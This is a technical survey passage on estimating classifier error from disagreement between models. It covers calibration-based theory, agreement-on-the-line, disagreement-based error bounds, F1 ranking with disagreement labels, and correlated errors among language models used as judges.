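### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explained the equality through calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Here the predicted probability of a class is the share of copies that choose it. Suppose we train a very large number of copies and collect all the photographs that 80% of them label "cat" and 20% label "dog". The copies are calibrated on these photographs if 80% of the photographs show cats.

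| True label | Share of the photographs | Copies that are wrong | Pairs of copies that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| Dog | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Average | | 32% | 32% |

If 80% of the copies vote "cat" on each photograph in a group, and 80% of those photographs show cats, two random copies disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The average error is the same, with 0.8 × 0.2 coming from the cats and 0.2 × 0.8 from the dogs. If both shares are q instead of 80%, both rates are 2q(1 − q). Since the rates are equal in every such group, they are also equal overall.

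The true labels in each group follow the same distribution as the votes, so a copy disagrees with another copy as often, on average, as it disagrees with the true labels. The table also shows that this equality can fail on individual examples, as Nakkiran and Bansal had observed. Disagreement is higher than error on each cat and lower than error on each dog.

Copies whose disagreement rate equals their test error are not as accurate as they could be. If 80% of a set of photographs show cats, the rest show dogs, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two, the best strategy is to label them all "cat", which gives an error of 20%. Copies that all did this would never disagree. The equality therefore depends on some of the copies' mistakes being random, and it would fail for a training method that always chose the most likely label for ambiguous photographs.

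### The general theorem and its error bound

Jiang and colleagues proved the result for any number of classes, any type of classifier and any source of randomness in training. The test data can come from a different source than the training data, as long as the copies are calibrated on the test data. A weak form of calibration is enough. For every value of q, among all pairs of an example and a class where a share q of the copies chose that class for that example, the class must be the true one in a share q of the pairs. This condition pools the classes, so overconfidence about cats can offset underconfidence about dogs.

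Real networks are never perfectly calibrated. Suppose only 70% of the photographs in the example show cats, so the copies are overconfident. The disagreement rate is still 0.32, because it doesn't depend on the true labels, but the error rises to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If 90% show cats, the copies are underconfident and the error falls to 0.26. The experimental results fit the overconfident case. Copies with the same training data are too similar, so their votes are too one-sided and their disagreement rate is lower than their error.

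The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) measures such deviations. For each vote share, one takes the difference between that share and the observed frequency, and weights it by how often the vote share occurs per example. The sum over all vote shares is the CACE, and Jiang and colleagues proved that

|average disagreement − average error| ≤ CACE

In the overconfident example, "cat" has 80% of the votes and is correct 70% of the time, while "dog" has 20% and is correct 30% of the time. The CACE is therefore 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, although the actual gap between disagreement and test error is only 0.06. The bound was similarly loose in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the CACE was between 0.044 and 0.101, three to four times the actual gap, but it ranked the four kinds of difference correctly.

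The theorem concerns the average over all possible pairs of copies, but in practice one pair is usually enough because disagreement hardly varies from pair to pair. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it typically deviated from the average by about 0.02. Calibration can't explain why one pair is enough, because the vote of only two copies is badly calibrated, with a CACE of 0.42 to 0.46.

Jiang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Let κ be a number between 1/2 and 1 such that no pair's disagreement exceeds κ times the sum of its two errors. If the equality holds on average, then

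variance of disagreement ≤ 2κ² × variance of error + (4κ² − 1) × (average error)²

The last term disappears if κ = 1/2, but it grows quickly as κ moves away from 1/2. For κ = 0.6 and an average error of 0.336, the formula allows a standard deviation of 0.22, about ten times what Jiang and colleagues observed. *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* (Jiang and Baek, 2022), a plain-language account of the work, still describes the success of single pairs as an open problem.

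### Kirsch and Gal's objections

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) argued that the theorem explains less than it seems. The probability that two copies agree on an example depends only on how the copies' votes are split among the classes. If 80% vote for one class and 20% for another, the probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Kirsch and Gal call this the predicted accuracy, because it is the accuracy a random copy would have if the true labels were distributed in the same proportions as the votes.

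The equality therefore means that predicted accuracy and actual accuracy are the same on average. Calibration is a stronger condition because it requires their distributions to match at every level, so the proof only has to take an average. In one of their examples, a model gives class A a probability of 0.2 when its true frequency is 0.7. The predicted accuracy is 0.68 but the actual accuracy is 0.38, so the disagreement rate would be 32% and the error 62%.

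The theorem also applies to a single network, as Jiang and colleagues point out. A network that outputs probabilities can supply two labels for each example, both drawn at random from those probabilities. If the network is calibrated, the rate at which the two labels differ equals the error rate of labels drawn this way. Disagreement between copies is thus closely related to the confidence scores that other researchers use to estimate accuracy, and it relies on a similar assumption. However, the votes of many networks tend to be better calibrated than the probabilities of one, which are usually overconfident.

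Kirsch and Gal object that the approach is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires true labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism. They replied that it seems possible to assume calibration when the new data come from the same source as the training data. That assumption is reasonable for the standard image networks they tested, but it is based on experience with similar networks, not on the theorem.

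Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They started with the test images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. On both datasets, the CACE and two other measures of calibration error rose with disagreement, and they were higher overall on CINIC-10. The upper bound on the gap between disagreement and test error is therefore loosest when the networks disagree most, which is when a developer most needs to know the error.

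However, the gap levelled off, and the error rose almost linearly with disagreement, with a constant offset. Kirsch and Gal concluded that the empirical pattern is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it. Their experiment weakens the guarantee more than the estimate. They also varied the images within one group of networks, whereas Jiang and colleagues varied the training settings, so the experiment does not directly test whether disagreement can rank differently trained networks.

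### The link to bias and variance

The equality can also be stated in terms of bias and variance. Write each copy's label as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen class, and write the true label in the same way. The squared distance between two different labels is then 2. A copy's expected squared distance from the truth is twice its error, and it is also the sum of squared bias and variance. The variance of the copies' labels equals their disagreement rate, so

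2 × error = squared bias + disagreement

Disagreement equals error exactly when squared bias equals variance. In the calibrated example with cats and dogs, both are 0.32 on average.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) compared bias and variance for individual test images. It used the networks' probabilities instead of their final labels, so its results do not directly test whether disagreement equals test error. For images the networks classified correctly, squared bias and variance were nearly equal. A straight line fitted to their logarithms had an R² of 0.98 to almost 1 in four combinations of network and dataset. For misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance, which means the networks tended to be wrong in the same way.

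The pattern appeared only in large networks. It disappeared when Chen and colleagues narrowed an eight-layer ResNet to a single filter in its first stage. They attribute the pattern to networks having enough capacity to fit their training data perfectly. Nakkiran and Bansal's classifiers and nearly all of Jiang and colleagues' networks also fitted theirs perfectly or almost perfectly, so it would be risky to assume that the equality holds for small or heavily regularised models.

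### Copies that make the same mistakes

Disagreement does not equal test error if every copy makes the same mistakes. Suppose a training algorithm has no randomness and always produces model A, which mislabelled four of the ten photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits. Any two copies then have a disagreement rate of 0, although each has an error of 0.40.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the copies are not calibrated. Every predicted label has 100% of the votes but only 60% of them are correct, which contributes 0.4 to the CACE. The two other classes for each photograph have no votes, yet one of them is correct for four of the ten photographs, which contributes another 0.4. The CACE is therefore 0.8, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.8. Without the true labels, a developer would see only ten unanimous votes, as they would if the model were perfect.

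Madani and colleagues gave the example of a learner that always outputs the same class, so its retrained copies never disagree even if it is often wrong. They added the training error to their estimate to catch such cases, since a constant answer would also be wrong on many training examples. This does not catch a learner that memorises its training data and gives one fixed answer to everything else, which they noted can have low disagreement, no training error and a high test error. They did not see such severe underestimates in their own experiments.

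Partly shared mistakes are more likely in practice. Suppose that every copy gives the same wrong labels to the same 50 of 1,000 test images, perhaps because the training data contain a systematic labelling mistake. On the other 950 images the equality holds, and the error and disagreement rates are both 8%, or 76 images. The overall disagreement rate is 7.6%, but the error is 12.6%. The estimate leaves out the 50 shared mistakes, and training more copies would not reveal them.

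Copies also need to differ enough in their training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* cites the equality but uses disagreement for another purpose.

That 2025 paper makes a tiny change to a network at a chosen point in training and measures how far the result departs from the unchanged run on CIFAR-10. Two runs that separate only near the end share most of their training, so there is no reason to expect their disagreement rate to match their error.

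### Training choices that remove disagreement

Developers often want retrained models to agree, because unstable predictions disrupt the systems that use them and can make decisions about people seem arbitrary. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that several common training methods can bring disagreement close to zero. The paper studies models that predict numbers and defines disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions.

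The proofs start from the ambiguity decomposition for two models:

disagreement = 2 × (error of model 1 + error of model 2 − 2 × error of their average)

For predictions of 8 and 14 and a true value of 10, this gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2 × 1) = 36, which is the squared difference between 8 and 14.

Two models that disagree strongly therefore have an average that is much more accurate than they are. For neural networks, a network of twice the size can compute this average by containing both models. If doubling the size would hardly reduce the error, the average cannot be much better than the two models, so they must already be close to each other. For models that are as accurate as their size allows,

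disagreement ≤ 4 × (lowest error at size n − lowest error at size 2n)

If the lowest error is 0.200 at one size and 0.198 at twice that size, disagreement is at most 0.008. At the first size, the error is 25 times that bound. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for regression trees, with depth in place of size, and for stacking, which combines the predictions of separately trained models by linear regression. For gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time to correct the remaining errors, their upper bound on disagreement is inversely proportional to the number of steps.

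They also describe a case in which developers' predictions agree long before they are accurate. Suppose that almost all the models available for stacking are useless and one in 1,000 is perfect. Two developers who each combine ten random models will almost certainly have only useless ones. The regression then gives these models no weight, so both developers get the same uninformative prediction. Their disagreement is close to zero, but their error is high. The error falls sharply only when they combine around 1,000 models and are likely to include a perfect one.

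Low disagreement of this kind means that a moderately larger model would not be much better, but the predictions may still be far from the truth, because the data may lack the necessary information or the method may be unable to use it. A developer who selected training methods by disagreement alone could therefore choose one that is consistently wrong.

The formula for two models also applies to classifiers if we write the two classes as 0 and 1, since the squared difference is then 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. For two copies with the same error, it becomes

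disagreement rate = 4 × (error − squared error of the copies' average)

The generalisation disagreement equality holds for such a pair if and only if averaging the two outputs removes a quarter of the squared error. In the calibrated example with cats and dogs, averaging reduces the squared error from 0.32 to 0.24. If averaging doesn't reduce the squared error at all, the disagreement rate is zero, however large the error is.

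## Disagreement on data from a new source

Developers most need to estimate error without labels when the data change. A team that moves a classifier to a new hospital or camera often has labelled examples from the old source but only unlabelled ones from the new. The generalisation disagreement equality can also hold on the new data, but developers cannot check its calibration condition there without labels.

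### Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality on PACS, whose four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) share seven classes. They trained pairs of ResNet50 networks on one style, then measured test error and disagreement on all four. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet.

Four styles give 12 pairs of a training style and a different test style. For the pretrained networks, disagreement was close to test error in all but three pairs: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. The two quantities were often closer for pretrained networks than for networks that started from random weights. This was unexpected, because pretraining should predispose both copies to the same features and so reduce their disagreement.

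The equality failed in three cases, all between photographs and drawn images, but it held approximately for models trained on cartoons and tested on photographs. So the visual difference between the styles wasn't enough to predict where the equality would fail. Jiang and colleagues called these results preliminary.

### Chest X-rays

*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) compared agreement with performance for models that diagnose chest X-rays, using several datasets. It measured agreement between models by kappa, and performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one. Some models performed well but disagreed with each other, and others agreed but performed poorly. For example, models performed well but disagreed on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in a dataset from the US National Institutes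 of Health.

These mismatches arise partly because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while kappa depends on the model's yes-or-no answers, which also require a cut-off score. The study set the cut-offs on the test data and found poor agreement on rare conditions.

Suppose ten of 1,000 patients are ill. Two models each flag all ten and 40 healthy patients, but they never flag the same healthy patient. Each model ranks every ill patient above at least 950 of the 990 healthy ones, so its AUC is at least 0.96. The models agree on 92% of patients, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.16. Conversely, two copies of a model that scores patients at random have a kappa of 1 and an AUC of about 0.5.

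The study attributes poor performance across datasets to differences in the labels, not in the images. Disagreement between models can't reveal such differences. If two hospitals use different criteria for pneumonia, the models make the same predictions for the same X-rays under both, so their disagreement rate stays the same even though their error changes.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A single pair of copies gives only one disagreement rate, with no way to tell whether it matches the error. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) looked for a pattern across many pairs instead. Earlier researchers had found that when many models are tested on old and new data, their accuracies on the two often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks lie close to nearly the same line. The agreement line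 can be found without labels, so it can replace the accuracy line.

Their simpler method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. For every pair of networks, calculate the share of old examples and the share of new examples on which the two agree.
2. Convert these shares to the probit scale, which turns a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1.
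3. Plot each pair as a point, with old agreement on the horizontal axis and new agreement on the vertical axis, and fit a straight line.
4. Convert a network's accuracy on labelled old data to the probit scale, apply the line to it, and convert the result back to a percentage.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images has a probit value of 1.645. The agreement line gives a probit value in fog of 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

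ALine-D also uses each network's own agreement on the new data. If agreement and accuracy follow the same line, the intercept cancels when one is subtracted from the other. On the probit scale, for any pair of networks,

mean new accuracy = new agreement + slope × (mean old accuracy − old agreement)

Suppose two networks are each 95% accurate on the old data, agree on 94% of it and agree on 86% of the new data. With the slope for fog, their estimated mean accuracy on the new data is 87.7%. Each pair of networks gives one equation relating their accuracies, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations. It needs at least three networks, because two give only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

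### Where the line works and fails

Baek and colleagues studied more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks. In six of the eight main comparisons, the accuracy and agreement lines both had an R² of at least 0.97, and their slopes were similar. For satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. The slopes differed by a statistically significant amount only for CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, where they were 0.768 and 0.839.

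Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, or iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The estimates in the last column are the agreement rates themselves.

| New data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Thresholded confidence | Agreement rate |
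|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, new photographs | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2, new photographs | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
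| RxRx1, microscope images | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The agreement rate alone was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points, so using the line makes the estimates much more accurate. Baek and colleagues' summary gives an error of at most 2 points where agreement lies on a line, but ALine-D's error was slightly above that on ImageNetV2 and clearly above it on CIFAR-10.2. They also write that ALine-D beat earlier methods even where there was no line, but average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs, with an error of 4.46 points.

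The networks can have different architectures or be snapshots of one network at different stages of training, and they don't need to satisfy the generalisation disagreement equality. With snapshots, ALine-D's average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2, so a developer can use the method without training a large collection of networks.

The method doesn't carry over to other kinds of model. On the foggy images, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models had accuracies on the same line as neural networks, but their agreement rates followed different lines. Baek and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

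A developer can see when the agreement rates do not form a line, a sign that the estimates may be poor. But the estimates can also be wrong when the rates do form a line. For example, if the new hospital changed its diagnostic criteria, every model's accuracy could fall while the agreement rates stayed the same.

### A search for the worst plausible labels

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, objected that such estimates are good on average but don't show how reliable any individual estimate is. This is a little unfair to agreement-on-the-line, where the plot gives some warning that an estimate may be unreliable. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the three earlier methods they tested usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. They therefore looked for an upper bound on the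 error instead of an estimate.

They define the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers as their disagreement rate on the new data minus their disagreement rate on the old data. If one of the "classifiers" is the true labelling, its disagreement with a model is the model's error. Therefore

new error = old error + discrepancy between the model and the true labelling

The last term is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labelling with a second classifier, the critic, which they train to agree with the model on old data and disagree with it on new data. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, the model's new error is at most its old error plus the critic's discrepancy.

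Suppose a model errs on 5% of the old data. The critic disagrees with it on 7% of the old data and 30% of the new data, a discrepancy of 23 points. The bound on the new error is then 28% before allowing for sampling error. With n old examples, m new ones and a permitted failure probability of δ, the allowance is

√[(n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

For 10,000 examples from each source and δ = 0.01, this is 3.4 points, which raises the bound to 31.4%.

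The choice of critics determines whether the bound is useful. An unrestricted critic could agree with the model on every old example and disagree on every new one, which would give a useless bound of 100% or more. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear classifiers on the network's internal features or final outputs. They argue that these are flexible enough to represent something close to the true labelling. The true labelling is also fixed in advance, while the critic is trained specifically to disagree with the model on new examples.

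This reasoning makes the central assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, assuming the critic's discrepancy is large enough is equivalent to assuming the bound holds. They consider it an improvement on assuming calibration because it is easier to judge in a particular case. For example, a change in diagnostic criteria could make the true labelling differ from the model in ways that no linear critic reproduces.

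The critic is also difficult to train. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training has to maximise a smooth substitute. Rosenfeld and Garg designed a substitute that produced more disagreement than earlier ones. But maximising a substitute may not maximise the true discrepancy, and if the critic falls short of that maximum, the bound can be too low.

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound held in nearly all their experiments, which covered satellite images, household objects and several other kinds of picture. It remained informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. The few violations all involved one type of learned features. The bound is deliberately pessimistic to make it reliable, but on average it was about as accurate as competing estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg also describe a score, calculated without new labels, that developers can use to trade some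 reliability for a tighter estimate.

### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler model

A comparison model can also provide a guarantee without any assumption about a critic, provided that the data do not change. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, start with a target model that is too complex for the usual mathematical guarantees. They then train a simpler model, called a surrogate, for which a good guarantee exists. Whenever the target is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two models give different labels. Hence

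target error ≤ surrogate error + disagreement rate

This inequality holds for any two classifiers on any data. Using it requires upper bounds on both terms on the right. The surrogate's bound comes from its own guarantee, and the bound on disagreement comes from a sample of unlabelled examples not used to train either model.

If the models disagree on k of m examples, the limit is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ. For δ = 0.01 and 108 disagreements among 10,800 examples, the limit is about 1.25%. For one disagreement among 108 examples, which is nearly the same observed rate, the limit is about 6%. In a test on handwritten digits, Bazinet and colleagues found that using more than one or two thousand examples brought little improvement.

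Both limits have to hold, so their failure probabilities add up. The published bounds have an overall confidence of 99%. The targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. The table shows the resulting upper limits on their error.

| Source of the surrogate's guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset and testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
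| Model compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Best other method of choosing a training subset | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| No surrogate, partition-based bound | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Target's measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |

Model compression works because a model with a very short description has little room to memorise its training data. Pick-To-Learn and the other subset methods train the surrogate on a small part of the data and use the rest to check it. PAC-Bayes applies to a network with random weights and penalises the distance between their distribution and one chosen in advance. The alternatives that don't use a surrogate were useless. One, based on the size of the network's weights, gave a limit of more than 300 million per cent on MNIST.

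The simplest approach, which amounts to testing the surrogate on labelled data, gave the best results, but testing the target itself would be better still. Bazinet and colleagues counted disagreements on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images. If those images had labels and the target misclassified 5.8% of them, the same binomial calculation would give an upper bound of about 6.5% on its error, instead of 17.4%. The surrogate is therefore useful mainly when labels are scarce and the target needs all of them for training.

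The inequality also gives a looser bound when the target is more accurate than its surrogate. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a test error of 14.95%, against 5.84% for the target, so the two must disagree on at least 9.11% of examples. Adding this to the surrogate's error gives 24.1%, and more unlabelled data could not bring the bound below that. Bazinet and colleagues list the difficulty of finding a good surrogate for a very complex model as a limitation.

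They also applied the method to two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which they trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Here they trained the surrogates partly to imitate the targets on the unlabelled reviews. The surrogates then depend on the sample used to measure disagreement, so the bound has to hold for all possible surrogates at once, which makes it looser.

The main result for these models concerns the Huber loss rather than the error rate. This loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true label, and it was at most 0.18 here. The comparison between models therefore uses the differences between their probabilities as well as their labels.

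| Target | Target's test loss | Surrogate's test loss | Bound for the surrogate | Bound for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.152 |

The bound for DistilBERT is about five times its test loss. Although GPT-2 was the better model, its bound is close to the maximum and so rules out very little. Bazinet and colleagues report that the bounds on both targets' error rates were below 50%, the level of random guessing.

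The difference between two models' error rates cannot exceed the rate at which they disagree. A developer who wants to replace a model with a cheaper version can use this inequality to limit the increase in error, without a guarantee for either model. For versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2 that stored each weight in four bits, the upper limit on disagreement was about 2%, so the replacement could raise the error by at most about two percentage points.

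These guarantees apply only to data from the original source. On data from a new hospital, the target's error would still be at most the surrogate's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. The developer could measure that rate on the new data, but the surrogate's error would be unknown because its guarantee would no longer hold.

### What labels for the disagreements leave open

A developer who can label only a few examples from the new source might choose just those on which two models disagree. These labels are enough to find out which model is more accurate, because the models are either both right or both wrong on every other example.

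The same labels may not determine which model has the higher F1, the usual form of the F-measure. F1 is twice the number of positive items a model finds, divided by the sum of the number of positive items in the data and the number the model predicts. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items. Models M and N agree in predicting that three items are positive and four are negative. On the other three, M predicts positive and N predicts negative, and labelling these shows that only one is positive.

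Suppose the developer also knows that four of the ten items are positive. The other three positives must be among the seven items on which the models agree, but the developer does not know which ones they are.

| | Other positives are among the items both label negative | Other positives are the items both label positive |
|---|---|---|
| M's F1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| N's F1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| M's accuracy | 20% | 80% |
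| N's accuracy | 30% | 90% |

N is ten points more accurate in both cases, but M has the higher F1 in one case and N in the other. We also can't tell from the labels for the disagreements whether the models are good or terrible, since M's accuracy could be 20% or 80%.

More generally, let s be the number of positives among the four items that both models label negative, and t the number among the three that both label positive. In this example, M has the higher F1 if 4 + s − 2t is above zero, and N if it is below. A similar formula applies to any two binary classifiers, so an auditor can check whether its sign is the same for every possible s and t.

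The ambiguity disappears if both models predict the same number of positives. Their F1 scores then have equal denominators, and the numerators differ only because of positives that one model finds and the other misses. The models disagree on all of these, so labelling the disagreements is enough to rank the models.

To see how often the problem arises, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined 3,200 pairs of existing models on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware, with 500 test items per task. In the data they reserved for the main analysis, about 21% of comparisons remained seriously ambiguous after every disagreement had a label, meaning that either model could still have been ahead by at least 0.01. Knowing the total number of positives reduced that share to about 11%.

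An auditor can resolve the remaining cases by labelling some of the agreements too. Across all 3,200 pairs, the models disagreed on an average of 54.5 items. With the best of three labelling orders, finding the exact ranking took 121 labels in total, and choosing a model within 0.01 of the better F1 took 75. Labelling the whole test set would take 500. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and only for the items in that test set, so data from another source would require a new audit.

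## Shared errors among language models

When two models agree, they may both be right or may have made the same mistake. This matters for language models because developers often use one to check another, although both may have learned from much of the same text. Public leaderboards publish each model's answers to thousands of questions, so researchers can count how often models get the same question wrong.

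### How often wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. Models A and B both mislabelled photographs 4, 9 and 10 and gave the same wrong label to two of them, so their rate would be 2 in 3. The measure excludes questions that both models get right, so accurate models do not look alike merely because they are accurate.

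Kim and colleagues measured how often two language models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The average rate was 0.60 on Helm and 0.42 on Hugging Face. If models picked among the wrong options at random, the rate would be 1/3 on Helm, where each question has three wrong options, and 0.127 on Hugging Face, where most have nine. Nearly every pair of models exceeded the chance rate.

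A regression then related each pair's rate to the models' characteristics. Coming from the same company raised the rate by 0.02 on Helm and 0.07 on Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, where more details of the models are public, a shared base architecture raised it by 0.08, and models of similar size also agreed more. Accuracy was still related to the rate after allowing for these factors. The table shows the regression's predicted rates for models from different companies, where "strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy.

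| Pair | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Two weak models | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Random choice among wrong options | 0.33 | 0.13 |

On Helm, the rate rises steadily with accuracy. On Hugging Face, two weak models agree slightly more than a strong and a weak one, so the pattern there is partly due to models of similar accuracy making similar mistakes.

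Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever they matched its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

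### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement, to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. The trend also held within individual subjects and was stronger for models trained to follow instructions. This result supports the finding by Kim and colleagues, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

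Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that chose the better of two responses. They calculated the correlation between the judges' mistakes on 400 response pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets with reference labels for the preferred response.

| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF error correlation |
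|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three judges in the last row made the most similar mistakes, even though they come from different companies. An average error rate from n judges with an average correlation of ρ is as precise as one from n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, which is 1.4 for these three.

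It is unclear why language models make similar errors. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models further training on preferences, a common step in building commercial models, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That training alone therefore does not seem to explain the similarity.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Chance would produce about five matches (38%), given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be a coincidence.

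### Hard questions, attractive options and flawed keys

Models can appear to share errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each model is 70% accurate overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each half, both are right or both are wrong on 70.5% of the questions, compared with the 58% expected from their overall accuracy, which gives an error consistency of 0.30.

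In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item so that the method could also account for especially tempting wrong options. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

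This does not prove that the models err independently, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If every model gets a question wrong for the same reason, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although one would expect those models to be similar. The excess correlation emerged as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can account for any pattern of shared errors.

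Jo and colleagues reached no conclusion about the Helm result. On Hugging Face, they allowed each model two kinds of ability and found two clusters of models. The clusters matched the models' developers and families better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that these models share some errors for reasons other than question difficulty.

A tempting wrong option can also make models' wrong answers match more often. If models that err on a four-option question choose one wrong option 75% of the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time, two independent models will match on 59% of their joint mistakes, almost exactly the Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may choose wrong options that are closer to the truth. Matches would then become more common as models improve, simply because better models rule out the implausible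 options.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) builds a baseline that allows for such options. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. It also splits shared failure into two factors: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often their answers then match. For models A and B these are 3/5 and 2/3, so the pair shares a wrong label on 2/5 of the photographs that at least one of them gets wrong. The baseline for the first factor uses only the two models' overall error rates, so hard questions can still inflate that factor.

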